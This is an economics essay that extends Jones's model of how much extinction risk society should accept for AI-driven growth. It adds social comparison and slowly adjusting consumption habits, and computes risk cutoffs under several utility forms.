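An analyst can easily correct the curvature for comparison but forget the factor 1 − a. Suppose a is 0.5 and R is 2. In the difference form, s is 1, so the analyst might use Jones's result for log utility and accept a 33% risk. In the ratio form, s is 1.5, and the same mistake leads to eight years of AI-driven growth and a 7.8% risk. Both recommendations are wrong. The planner should never start, because v starts at 6, which is already above the correct target of 5.

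The mistake comes from valuing growth for everyone at what one person would pay to get richer alone. Economists have had a similar argument about safety regulation. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, Frank and Sunstein (2001) imagine two workers who can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week, but also gains the equivalent of $100 from earning more than the other and loses as much from earning less. Whatever one worker does, the other is better off in the risky job, so both take it. An observer would infer from their choices that they value safety at less than $50 a week, although both would be happier if both had the safe job.

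Frank and Sunstein argue that regulators who infer the value of life from such choices will therefore set it too low. Using a comparison weight, a, of about one-third from a Dutch study, they estimate that a worker who pays $1,000 a year for a given reduction in risk would pay about $1,333 if everyone else paid as well. Dividing $1,000 by 1 − a gives $1,500 instead, because paying $1,500 when everyone else does too hurts a worker as much as paying $1,000 alone.

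Their other estimate comes from the pay of research chemists. The most productive chemists earn only slightly more than their colleagues, which Frank and Sunstein interpret partly as a price for being at the top of the group. After adjusting for other explanations, they infer that a chemist would be equally happy with a $4,000 raise that nobody else gets or a $10,000 raise that everybody gets, which implies a comparison weight of 0.6.

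The correction depends on how researchers measured the value of life. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013), in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time*, study how much a government should spend on shared goods, such as a stable climate. If researchers ask what a person would pay while others' consumption stays the same, the government should divide the answer by 1 − a, leaving aside complications from income taxes. If they describe a referendum in which everyone pays the same amount, the division is unnecessary because people already account for others' payments.

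If Jones's figure of 6 had come from a referendum question, then with a = 0.5 and s = 1 the planner would run the AI for 40 years after all, and dividing the figure by 1 − a would wrongly keep the planner from starting it. But Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman also find that the referendum question does not give such a simple rule when people compare themselves with what others consumed in the past.

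The correction also assumes that people compare consumption but not survival. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007), a choice experiment with a random sample of Swedes, partly supports this. On average, respondents cared a great deal about having more income and better cars than others, but not about having safer cars. The distinction may be less clear, since *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) found that comparison also matters for vacations and insurance. If a tenth of the value of safety came from being safer than others, the factor for a = 0.3 would be 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, instead of 0.7.

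Kniesner and Viscusi (2002) reject Frank and Sunstein's whole adjustment in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They see no reason to believe that relative position matters for people's decisions or for regulation. They later tested the idea on American wage data in *Value of a Statistical Life*. If Frank and Sunstein were right, accounting for a worker's rank in the wage distribution should have raised the estimated value of life, but it lowered the estimate by 25–33%.

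A reduction of that size would lower v from 6 to between 4 and 4.5. With R = 2 and no comparison, the planner would then accept a risk of about 7% instead of 4.4%. One weakness of the test is that a worker's rank depends on the same wage the researchers are trying to explain, so controlling for rank may remove some of the extra pay for dangerous work and understate the price of safety.

### When the stopping rule picks the worst moment

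The stopping rule compares the extra extinction risk from running the AI slightly longer with the extra growth. It identifies the best stopping point if v rises with consumption, because the AI is then worth running at first but not later. v always rises with consumption when s is at least 1. Jones set aside the case of γ below 1, but in the difference form s can fall below 1 even when R is well above 1.

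For R = 1 and a = 0.3, s is 0.7 and

v(C) = 2.33 + 3.67 × C^(−0.3).

The value of a year of life now falls as people get richer, from 6 towards 2.33, so it never reaches 7, the level at which the planner should stop. The planner's best choice is therefore to run the AI for ever, even though this makes extinction certain in the end. After 100 years the chance of survival is 37%, but consumption has grown 22,000-fold and expected utility has risen from 6 to about 19. In the ratio form, with the same R and a, s is 1 and the planner stops after 14 years.

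In other cases the rule produces a stopping point, but a very bad one. With R = 2 and the chemists' weight of 0.6, s is 0.8 in the difference form and v(C) is 2 + 4 × C^(−0.2). The target is 4, which v reaches after about 35 years, when consumption has grown 32-fold. Expected utility falls until then, reaching a minimum of 5.7, compared with the 6 that people have without any AI. It then rises without limit, returning to 6 after 69 years, when consumption is 1,024 times today's level and the chance of survival is one half.

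Looking only at the first year would also mislead. Since a is above 0.4, running the AI for a short time isn't worthwhile, but when s is below 1 the planner may still choose to start it. The choice depends on how fast utility grows in the long run. That rate approaches (1 − s)g a year, while the probability of survival falls at rate δ, so running the AI forever is worthwhile whenever (1 − s)g is greater than δ. With s = 0.8, utility eventually grows at 2% a year, which exceeds the yearly risk of 1%.

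The safe procedure is to calculate expected utility, e^(−δT) · U(C), for every length of run, including zero and very long ones. A similar error has already occurred in work on Jones's model. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* includes a table of how long to pause AI, but according to a note from August 2025, the code had found local optima instead of global ones. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases.

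A planner who accepts near-certain extinction for ever more consumption is hard to take seriously. Jones prefers γ above 1 for much the same reason. Ruling out such a planner in the difference form requires s above 1, so individual risk aversion R must exceed 1/(1 − a). For a = 0.5, R must exceed 2, and some of the estimates that Johansson-Stenman and Sterner collected are lower than that.

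## Accepting risk for a large and lasting acceleration

In Jones's richer model, society accepts a one-time risk of extinction, and if it survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. With γ = 2, the highest risk society would accept is 4.9%. Adding a comparison weight of 0.5 can lower that cutoff to 2.6% or raise it to 23.5%, depending on what the analyst takes γ = 2 to measure.

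The results below for a comparison weight above zero come from putting the ratio and difference forms into Jones's published model, and are not his own. As in the simpler model, people compare themselves with what others consume now, and a year of life is worth 6 years of today's consumption to someone who is the only one paying for it.

### Welfare when growth never stops

When everyone consumes C times today's amount, each person's yearly utility is again

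U(C) = 6 + (1 − a) × (C^(1−s) − 1)/(1 − s).

At growth rate g, C is e^(gt) after t years. The planner multiplies the utility of year t by e^(−dt), where d is the effective discount rate of 2%, and adds up all the years. A constant 6 adds up to 6/d, and C^(1−s) adds up to 1/(d + (s − 1)g). Putting these together and multiplying by d gives

W(g) = 6 + (1 − a) × g/(d + (s − 1)g).

Multiplying W by d turns it into an average of yearly utility over the whole future, with later years counting for less. The 6 is what that average would be if consumption never grew, and the rest comes from growth. The multiplication doesn't affect the cutoff, because it scales welfare with and without AI equally.

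The formula holds when d + (s − 1)g is positive, which is always true if s is at least 1. If s is far enough below 1, utility grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and welfare is infinite.

The risk cutoff is

1 − W(2%)/W(10%).

Without comparison, a is 0 and s equals γ. For γ = 2, W is 6 + 0.02/0.04 = 6.5 at 2% growth and 6 + 0.10/0.12 = 6.83 at 10%, so the cutoff is 4.9%. For γ = 3, W is 6.33 at 2% growth and 6.45 at 10%, so the cutoff is 1.9%. Both cutoffs match Jones's results.

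### Two ways to keep the 2

In Jones's model, individual risk aversion, R, and social curvature, s, both equal γ = 2. When people compare their consumption with that of others, at most one of the two can stay at 2 in the ratio and difference forms of utility.

If the analyst keeps s at 2 and a is 0.5, growth contributes half as much as before, so W is 6.25 at 2% growth and 6.42 at 10%. The cutoff falls to 2.6%. The ratio and difference forms give the same results because the planner's formula contains only a, s and today's value of life. The forms differ only in the R of individuals in the model, which is 3 in the ratio form and 4 in the difference form.

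If the analyst instead keeps R at 2, then with a = 0.5, s is 1.5 in the ratio form and 1 in the difference form.

- In the ratio form, W is 6 + 0.5 × 0.02/0.03 = 6.33 at 2% growth and 6 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.07 = 6.71 at 10%. The cutoff is 5.7%.
- In the difference form, W is 6 + 0.5 × 0.02/0.02 = 6.5 at 2% growth and 6 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.02 = 8.5 at 10%. The cutoff is 23.5%.

| What stays at 2 | Form | R | s | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
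|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (no comparison) | – | 2 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Social curvature | Ratio | 3 | 2 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Social curvature | Difference | 4 | 2 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Individual risk aversion | Ratio | 2 | 1.5 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Individual risk aversion | Difference | 2 | 1 | 23.5% | 100% |

The 100% means that the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, because utility has no ceiling when s is 1.

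Adding comparison while keeping s at 2 also raises individual risk aversion, to R = 4 in the difference form. When R is held at 4, too, comparison raises the tolerable risk, from a cutoff of 1.0% in the standard calculation to 2.6%.

### Why the cutoff rises and then falls

With R held at 2, the ratio form gives these results as the comparison weight changes:

| Comparison weight a | Contribution of 2% growth | Contribution of 10% growth | Gain from AI | Risk cutoff |
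|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 5.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the ratio form, s − 1 equals (1 − a)(R − 1), so a and g enter the formula for W only through the product (1 − a)g. Adding comparison therefore has the same effect as multiplying every growth rate in the standard model by 1 − a. With a = 0.5, the planner in effect chooses between 1% and 5% growth instead of 2% and 10%.

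Halving both growth rates lowers utility more in the slow economy. At 10% growth, people soon come close to the utility ceiling of 7, and at 5% they still get there fairly quickly. At 2% they approach it slowly, and at 1% more slowly still. A moderate comparison weight therefore reduces the value of life without AI by more than it reduces the value of life with AI, which makes the gamble more attractive. When a is close to 1, effective growth is so slow that utility rises little in either economy, and the gain from AI disappears.

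The cutoff peaks at 5.7%, when a = 0.59. Comparison lowers the cutoff below 4.9% only if a is above 0.83. Of the estimates that Johansson-Stenman and Sterner report, only those from happiness studies are that high. Unless those estimates are right, an analyst who accepts the ratio form and an R of 2 can nearly ignore comparison in this model.

With infinite consumption, the cutoff in the ratio form rises from 7.1% without comparison towards 14.3% as a approaches 1, then drops to zero when a is exactly 1. This is because infinite consumption takes utility to its ceiling however small the benefit of each doubling, unless there is no benefit at all. The 14.3% is best treated as a curiosity of the formula.

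In the difference form, the cutoff rises with a at realistic weights, without a later fall. It is 8.1% at a = 0.25 and 23.5% at a = 0.5. From a = 0.6 up, welfare at 10% growth is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. If s stays at 2 instead, the cutoff falls steadily as a rises, from 4.9% to 3.8% at a = 0.25 and 1.3% at a = 0.75.

### Small gains and large ones

In the simpler model, comparison with a = 0.5 halved the risk worth taking for a 1% rise in everyone's consumption. But with the same a and R, comparison raises the risk worth taking for 10% growth. The next table shows some intermediate cases, again with R = 2 and a = 0.5. The 30% row uses the growth rate that Growiec and Prettner assume.

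| Growth with AI | No comparison | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.85% | 0.80% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 52% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 9.5% | 100% |

In the ratio form, an AI that raised growth from 2% to anything below about 3.4% would justify accepting less risk than in the standard calculation, and one that raised it above that rate would justify accepting more.

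When people compare their consumption with that of others, an extra dollar for everyone is worth less today, but its value falls more slowly as people get richer. Comparison therefore reduces the value of a small gain at today's level of consumption. A lasting acceleration brings most of its gains in later decades, when people are already much richer, so its value also depends on that slower decline.

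For example, in the ratio form with R = 2, raising consumption from today's level to infinity raises yearly utility from 6 to 7, with or without comparison. The first doubling of consumption provides 0.5 of that rise without comparison, but only 0.29 with a = 0.5. Ordinary growth of 2% would provide this doubling anyway, within 35 years. AI mostly adds consumption beyond that point, where 0.71 of the rise in utility remains with comparison, instead of 0.5.

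This argument would fail for the ratio form if there were no ordinary growth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever and AI would multiply it by 16 at once, the cutoff would be 1 − 6/U(16), which is 13.5% without comparison and 11.1% in the ratio form. The ratio form's cutoff never exceeds the one without comparison, however large the jump. The difference form gives 18.8%, because it removes the ceiling and increases the total benefit of a large enough boom.

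In the difference form, even a slight permanent rise in the growth rate is worth more risk than in the standard calculation, as the 2.5% row shows, because it compounds into a large gain in the distant future. The result reverses only if the gain comes soon and doesn't last, such as when everyone consumes 1% more for one year.

### Patience and longer lives

Jones also lowers the discount rate to give future generations more weight. At an effective rate of 0.55%, his cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the rate does.

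For 10% growth and R = 2, the same change in the discount rate lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.4% without comparison and from 5.7% to 3.7% in the ratio form with a = 0.5. In the difference form, it raises the cutoff from 23.5% to 48%. Utility in that form is logarithmic in everyone's consumption, so the utility gap between the fast and slow economies keeps widening, and a patient planner gives more weight to the distant years when it is largest. As the discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 80%. A lower discount rate therefore favors caution only if utility has an upper bound.

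Comparison matters less if AI also lengthens life. When Jones lets AI halve ordinary mortality, the cutoff for γ = 2 is 29%. With a = 0.5, it is 27% if s stays at 2 and 30% in the ratio form if R stays at 2. These cutoffs are close because most of the benefit is extra years, and the calculation assumes that people don't mind whether others live longer too. Only the difference form gives a very different figure, 48%.

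The cutoffs again depend on the value of life. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, the R = 2 cutoffs with a = 0.5 become 7.3% for the ratio form and 29% for the difference form. If the original value of 6 was what people would pay when everyone else pays too, the factor 1 − a drops out of the formula for W, and the cutoffs are 10.3% and 36%. In that case, keeping s at 2 gives exactly Jones's 4.9%.

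### What individual choices measure

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner describe social curvature (s) as the risk aversion a person would show when making a risky choice on behalf of the whole population. Individual risk aversion (R) concerns only that person's own consumption. A choice is therefore evidence about R if the outcome doesn't change the neighbours' consumption, and about s if the neighbours gain or lose too.

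Home insurance comes close to the definition of R, since a burglary usually hits a single household. *Decision Making in Social Contexts* (Friedl 2017) describes a study by Justin Sydnor of 50,000 American home insurance policies. Customers could pay an average of $100 more to lower their deductible, the part of a loss they cover themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Most did, although only about one in twenty made a claim, which made the extra cover worth about $25 on average. Explaining this by diminishing marginal utility alone requires an implausibly high R, so something else must make people dislike small losses. Demand for this kind of insurance is therefore weak evidence of how much less a rich person values another dollar.

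Work decisions avoid that problem because they need not involve any risk. When someone's hourly wage rises, they earn more for each hour of work, but they are also richer and value each dollar less. If marginal utility falls quickly, they will want to work much less. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, used this reasoning to infer risk aversion from 33 sets of estimates of how working hours respond to wages and other income. The average was 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. Allowing for the possibility that people value consumption more when they work more raises the average to 0.97. Chetty concludes that a value much above 2 would contradict the evidence on working hours.

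Some of these studies use lottery winnings, which raise one household's wealth but not its neighbours'. Others use tax reforms, which change many people's pay at once, so these studies mix R with s.

Portfolio choice is harder to classify. Friend and Blume, whom Johansson-Stenman and Sterner cite, concluded from the demand for risky assets that risk aversion is generally above 1 and probably above 2. A household that buys shares doesn't change what anyone else consumes, but if its neighbours own the same shares, a crash makes them poorer too and lowers the reference. The household's choice then reflects s, whereas it reflects R if the neighbours own none.

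Whether comparison raises or lowers the cutoff in the ratio form also depends on R. The next table uses a = 0.5 and 10% growth.

| R | No comparison | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 24% | 100% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

When R is about 1, Chetty's higher average, comparison in the ratio form makes the planner more careful, but they would still accept a risk of nearly one in four. When R is 0.71, his lower average, the standard planner would accept any risk short of certainty, while a planner using the ratio form would accept a risk of up to 56%.

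### What shared risks measure

Friedl and two colleagues directly compared individual and shared losses in an experiment with 149 students in Kiel. They gave each student €10, which the student had a 50% chance of losing, and asked whether the student would insure it at prices from €4 to €6.25. In four groups, each student's loss was independent of the others'. In the other four, either everyone in the group lost the money or nobody did.

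Students would pay an average of €5.35 for insurance against an individual loss and €5.04 against a shared one. At the fair price of €5, 73% insured against the individual loss and 56% against the shared one. People seem less worried about losing when they know that others will lose too, as one would expect if s is lower than R. Some similar experiments have found no difference.

We can't infer the size of either number from the amounts. Someone with an R of 2 who spends €10,000 a year should pay only about a quarter of a cent more than €5. The students paid far more than that for individual insurance, so they must have been reacting to the €10 itself and not to its effect on their standard of living.

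Friedl and colleagues explain their result by a dislike of inequality in either direction. If a flood hits the whole street and only one household has insurance, that household is better off than its neighbours. In their model this makes it less happy, whereas in the ratio and difference forms it would be happier. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Friedl also describes work by Rohde and Rohde in which people preferred risks that struck members of a group separately to risks that struck everyone together. This finding partly supports Jones's worry that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

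Floods are an example of a shared risk. Few Americans who could buy flood insurance do so, even though the government subsidises it. Comparison with others is one proposed reason, but people may also ignore unlikely events or expect government help after a disaster. The evidence on the last two explanations is mixed.

Data on whole economies are more relevant for the planner. Many economists estimate curvature by relating consumption growth to the returns on assets. This method assumes that people save until a dollar saved brings as much expected utility as a dollar spent now. In national data, everyone's consumption rises and falls together, so if people compare themselves with others, the estimate is closer to s than to R.

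Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. They found that journals' tendency to favour large and statistically significant results exaggerates the average published estimate about sevenfold. After correcting for this, they get averages of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The economics studies more often look at the whole economy, and the finance studies look almost exclusively at asset prices. But the sample mixes household and national data, so none of these averages is a clean measure of s.

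The risk cutoff varies widely across this range. With a = 0.5, it is 23.5% for s = 1, 2.6% for s = 2 and 0.15% for s = 7. Elminejad and colleagues also found that researchers most often set risk aversion to 10 in their models, far above most estimates. In Jones's model, γ = 10 would give a cutoff of 0.14%.

They also cite a separate analysis of how readily people shift consumption between years when interest rates change. Its result corresponds to a curvature of 3 in the standard utility function. This may be more relevant evidence, since consumption in Jones's model is no longer uncertain once humanity has survived the gamble. If s is 3 and a is 0.5, the cutoff is 1.0%.

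The history of working hours also provides evidence about s. Over the past century, nearly everyone's wages rose and hours fell somewhat. Chetty finds that this long trend implies slightly higher curvature than studies of individuals do. Under the difference form with a = 0.5, the trend should have implied half as much curvature as those studies. The ratio form fits better because it makes s larger than R when R is below 1. With R = 0.71 and a = 0.5, s would be 0.86. This is weak evidence for the ratio form, because Chetty wasn't testing for social comparison, his long-run figures use some inputs from other studies, and hours may have fallen for reasons unrelated to pay.

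### Which number to keep at 2

Jones's own reasons for preferring γ above 1 support keeping social curvature at 2. Macroeconomists, who study whole economies, usually prefer γ above 1, and he dislikes a planner who would accept almost any risk for infinite consumption. Both reasons concern what happens when everyone gets richer together, so someone who finds them convincing has formed a view about s. Learning that people compare themselves with their neighbours is no reason to abandon that view. With social curvature kept at 2, comparison lowers the cutoff to 2.6%.

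This result requires an R of 3 in the ratio form or 4 in the difference form. These values are within the range from finance but clearly above Chetty's limit.

Keeping individual risk aversion at 2 is consistent with how the value of life is estimated. That value comes from what individuals pay for their own safety, so it makes sense to take risk aversion from individual choices as well. Insurance decisions, lottery winnings and wage changes provide many such choices, while nobody chooses a consumption level for the whole population. But getting from R to s requires a formula for comparison, and with a = 0.5 the cutoff is 5.7% under one common formula and 23.5% under the other.

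R and s can both be 2 if the formula is neither a ratio nor a difference. In the family of utility functions that Johansson-Stenman and Sterner use, this happens when ω, the number that distinguishes the two forms, is also 2. When others consume more, people are then less happy but don't want another dollar any more than before. With a = 0.5, the cutoff is again 2.6%. Turri's formula, in which comparison grows with wealth, gives the same result if today's comparison weight is 0.5 and k is 1.

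With R = 2 and a = 0.5, comparison raises the cutoff above Jones's 4.9% if ω is below about 1.16 and lowers it if ω is higher. The ratio form's ω of 1 is only slightly below this threshold. Researchers could find out whether people's ω is above or below the threshold by asking someone who consumes twice the average how much extra money would make up for everyone else getting a dollar more. An answer below about $1.12 would mean that comparison makes the gamble on AI more attractive.

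## Adding slow habits: when the growth rate matters more than the level

If the reference adjusts instantly, a general boom leaves nobody ahead of it. But people probably need time to get used to a new standard, so fast-growing consumption could stay ahead of the reference for as long as the growth lasts.

To model the delay, let C be everyone's consumption and H the reference. The reference moves towards consumption at the rate

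dH/dt = θ(C − H),

where θ is the habit speed. *Consumption Models with Habit Formation*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, has a yearly version, in which next year's reference equals this year's plus a fixed fraction of the gap. The notes warn that "habit" here doesn't mean a routine, such as saving every payday. It means that past consumption makes present consumption less satisfying.

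The examples below use θ = 0.2. After a jump in consumption, the reference H closes half the gap in about three and a half years and 86% of it in ten. Equivalently, H is a weighted average of past consumption in which older years count for less, and the average age of the consumption it reflects is five years. When θ is very high, H adjusts almost immediately, which is the instant-comparison case again.

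### Where the model comes from

Ryder and Heal (1973), in *Optimal Growth with Intertemporally Dependent Preferences*, added an average of past consumption to the theory of economic growth. In 1990 George Constantinides used this kind of habit to explain why stocks return so much more than safe bills. In his model, utility depends on the difference between a person's current consumption and a reference level based on their own past consumption.

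*Comparison Utility in a Growth Model* (Carroll, Overland and Weil, 1997) compares an "inward-looking" economy, where people judge their consumption against their own past consumption, with an "outward-looking" one, where they judge it against other people's. The paper then models a shock that destroys part of each economy's capital. With standard utility, neither saving nor growth would react. With either kind of comparison, both fall for a time because people try to protect the consumption they are used to, and the initial fall is larger in the inward-looking economy. Growth is higher in the outward-looking economy, but people there have lower utility because nobody considers how their own spending raises the standard for others.

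The same economists later applied the habit model to a puzzle about saving. Countries that grow fast also save a lot, and evidence at the time suggested that the growth comes first. Standard theory predicts the reverse, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation* (Overland, Carroll and Weil, 2000) showed that habits can explain the pattern. According to the Johns Hopkins notes, one reason is that spending more today also raises the reference level for tomorrow, so habits make people more willing to postpone spending.

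None of this research weighed the value of growth against the risk of extinction. The results below come from adding a slowly adjusting reference level to Jones's published model, and are not his own. The reference level is external. As before, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to someone who pays for it while the reference level stays fixed.

### How far ahead steady growth keeps people

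If consumption grows at a constant rate g, the reference eventually grows at the same rate but stays behind. Its growth is θ(C − H), which must then equal gH. Dividing by θH gives

C/H = 1 + g/θ.

Gómez (2010) derives the same expression in *The welfare cost of external habits* for an economy in which people choose how much to save. With θ = 0.2, the reference lags consumption by roughly five years, so consumption is 1.10 times the reference at 2% growth and 1.50 times at 10%.

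In the ratio form, utility depends on C/H^a, which can be rewritten as

C^(1−a) × (1 + g/θ)^a.

The left-hand factor contains the level of consumption and the right-hand one its growth rate. With instant comparison, the growth factor is 1, so only the level matters. With a slow reference and a = 1, the level drops out and happiness depends only on the growth rate. A society growing at 10% is then happier than one growing at 2%, however rich either is. Moving from 2% to 10% growth raises log utility by log(1.50/1.10), or 0.31, for as long as the faster growth lasts. One person would gain the same amount from consuming 36% more while the reference stayed fixed.

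A comparison weight above 1 would make people worse off as their society got richer. *An Optimising Model for Monetary Policy Analysis* (1998), a paper from Australia's central bank that uses the ratio form, rules out such weights for that reason.

In the difference form, utility depends on C − aH, which under steady growth is

C × (1 − a/(1 + g/θ)).

The level of consumption keeps its full effect here, and faster growth also raises the share of consumption above the standard. If a is 0.55, the standard takes up 0.55/1.10, or half, of consumption at 2% growth and 37% at 10% growth. The surplus therefore rises from 50% to 63% of consumption. This larger surplus also makes people less afraid of individual losses. If γ is 1, individual risk aversion, R, falls from 2 to about 1.6.

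Turri's formula, in which comparison matters more as people get richer, connects the two extremes. With half the weight on comparison today and k equal to 1, the quantity that determines utility approaches 2C/H as consumption grows without limit. A very rich society growing at 2% would approach 2.2, and one growing at 10% would approach 3.0. In this model, a poor society gains a good deal from a higher level of consumption, but a rich enough society can gain noticeably only by growing faster.

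### The cutoff for permanently faster growth

Take log utility and a = 1. Without AI, consumption stays at 1.10 times the reference and yearly utility stays at 6 forever. With AI, once the economy has settled into 10% growth, yearly utility is 6.31. Ignoring the years it takes to get there, the risk cutoff is 1 − 6/6.31, or 4.9%. It would be 36% without any comparison and zero with instant comparison. (Jones's own 4.9%, for γ = 2, is the same number by coincidence.)

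When growth speeds up, consumption starts at 1.10 times the reference and takes about five years to make three-quarters of the 0.31 gain. Counting this transition lowers the cutoff slightly, to 4.6%.

With a = 0.5, the delay hardly matters, because half of the weight is on the level of consumption and the benefits of a higher level keep accumulating. Average yearly utility is still 6.5 at 2% growth. At 10% growth, the slow reference adds half of 0.31 to the 8.5 under instant comparison, for a total of 8.655. The cutoff therefore rises from 23.5% under instant comparison to 1 − 6.5/8.655, or 24.9%.

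The next table gives the corresponding figures for R = 2. In its last row, half of today's consumption is above the standard in both cases, which requires a = 0.5 with instant comparison and a = 0.55 with a slow reference.

| Utility function | Instant comparison | Slow reference, ignoring the transition | Slow reference, with the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, R = 1, a = 1 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
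| Ratio, R = 1, a = 0.5 | 23.5% | 24.9% | 24.8% |
| Ratio, R = 2, a = 0.5 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Difference, R = 2 | 23.5% | 24.6% | 24.5% |

An analyst who accepts the survey average for a, about 0.5, can therefore leave slow habits out of this calculation without much harm. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters far more. Slow habits become important if a is close to 1, as some happiness studies suggest it is. With log utility and a = 0.9, the delay raises the cutoff from 6.2% to 9.8%.

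Near a = 1, the result also depends on the habit speed θ, which is only an assumption here. With a = 1, log utility and the transition included, the cutoff is 7.1% if θ is 0.1 and 1.2% if θ is 1. People take about seven years to get halfway used to something new in the first case and about eight months in the second, and both are plausible.

Patience matters very little when a is 1. Lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% raises the cutoff only from 4.6% to 4.8%. In every later year, the fast economy is ahead by 0.31 units of utility and extinction destroys 6, so giving the future more weight increases both by the same proportion. Under log utility without comparison, the same change raises the cutoff from 36% to 60%, because the fast economy's lead grows every year.

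### A richer world that grows no faster

AI could also raise consumption once without changing later growth. Suppose everyone's consumption is 1% higher from this year on than it would have been, and ordinary growth continues at 2%. With a = 1, people start out 1% further ahead of the reference than usual. This extra lead then shrinks at a yearly rate of θ + g, or 22%. That is slightly faster than θ, the rate at which the reference closes the gap, because consumption normally runs ahead of the reference.

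With a discount rate of 2%, a lasting gain of 1 a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50. A gain that starts at 1 and fades at 22% a year is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.22) = 4.2. The rise in level is therefore worth about 8% of its value without habits. For other comparison weights, the share that remains is

1 − a + a × d/(d + θ + g),

which is 54% when a is 0.5, compared with the 50% that remains under instant comparison.

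Under log utility with a = 1, the 1% rise would justify an extinction risk of 1 in 7,200. Without comparison it would justify 1 in 700. (The earlier figure of 1 in 600 assumed no ordinary growth.)

The utility gain from a larger jump in consumption fades in much the same way. If everyone's consumption doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 2%, log utility with a = 1 would immediately rise by 0.69. That gain would shrink to 0.18 after five years and 0.06 after ten. Consumption would stay at twice what it would otherwise have been, but people would get most of the extra satisfaction in the first few years.

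Jones's simpler model describes such a rise in level. With instant comparison and social curvature of at least 1, its planner never starts the AI if a is 0.4 or more. A slow reference makes the planner slightly more willing to start it, because people enjoy the gain before they get used to it. With no later growth, the gain from comparison fades at rate θ and keeps d/(d + θ) = 9% of its value. The factor 1 − a in the starting rule becomes 1 − 0.91a, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.44, which is still below the survey average.

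### A boom that ends

Growth of 10% forever is a convenient assumption rather than a forecast. A boom might last only until AI had automated most of what it could. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 10%, stays there for 20 years and then drops back to 2%. The table shows this case for a society with log utility in the ratio form.

| Year | Consumption (today = 1) | Consumption relative to the reference | Yearly utility, a = 1 | Yearly utility, a = 0.5 |
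|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.39 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.47 | 6.29 | 6.65 |
| 20 (boom ends) | 7.4 | 1.50 | 6.31 | 7.15 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 1.21 | 6.09 | 7.10 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 1.13 | 6.03 | 7.11 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 6.00 | 7.20 |

With a = 1, most of the improvement comes in the first five years. Later years of the boom add thousands of dollars to everyone's consumption but little satisfaction, because by then the reference is rising almost as fast as consumption. When growth slows, utility falls immediately. Ten years after the boom ends, utility is almost back to 6, although people consume five times as much as they would have without the AI.

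With a = 0.5, people keep a large part of the gain, but utility still drops for about five years after the boom and takes 15 years to regain its peak, even though nobody's consumption ever falls. The difference form with a = 0.55 behaves similarly. Consumption above the standard shrinks by 5% in the first four years of slower growth and takes about ten years to recover.

The decline would be worse if growth stopped. With a = 1, the reference would catch up fully with consumption, and utility would fall below today's 6 about six and a half years after the boom, eventually settling at 5.90. This would happen even with consumption more than seven times today's level, because consumption would have stopped rising.

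The planner should therefore accept less risk for a temporary boom than for a permanent one. For the 20-year boom that ends in 2% growth, the cutoff is 15.9% with log utility and no comparison, 9.8% with a = 0.5 and 1.6% with a = 1. The 1.6% cutoff is about a third of the 4.6% cutoff for permanent growth. An analyst who sets a close to 1 has to decide how long AI-driven growth can last, because with habits this strong a temporary boom has almost no lasting effect on utility.

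### Does growth itself make people happier?

The slow-habit model implies that people in a growing economy are better off than people who consume the same amount in a stagnant one. In *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (2018), Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues compared self-reported well-being with economic growth, estimating separate effects for expansions and contractions. Their data included Gallup polls from more than 150 countries, a health survey of 2.3 million Americans, and European polls covering four decades. They found that well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth.

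This fits the idea that the direction of change matters, but the habit formulas predict a much smaller asymmetry. Suppose two economies have the same level of consumption, but one is growing steadily at 2% and the other is shrinking at 2%, with θ = 0.2. In the ratio form with log utility, the harm from shrinking is only 1.1 times the benefit from growing. In the difference form with a = 0.55, it is 1.4 times the benefit. A ratio above two would require people to dislike losses more than these formulas allow, or recessions to hurt them in some other way.

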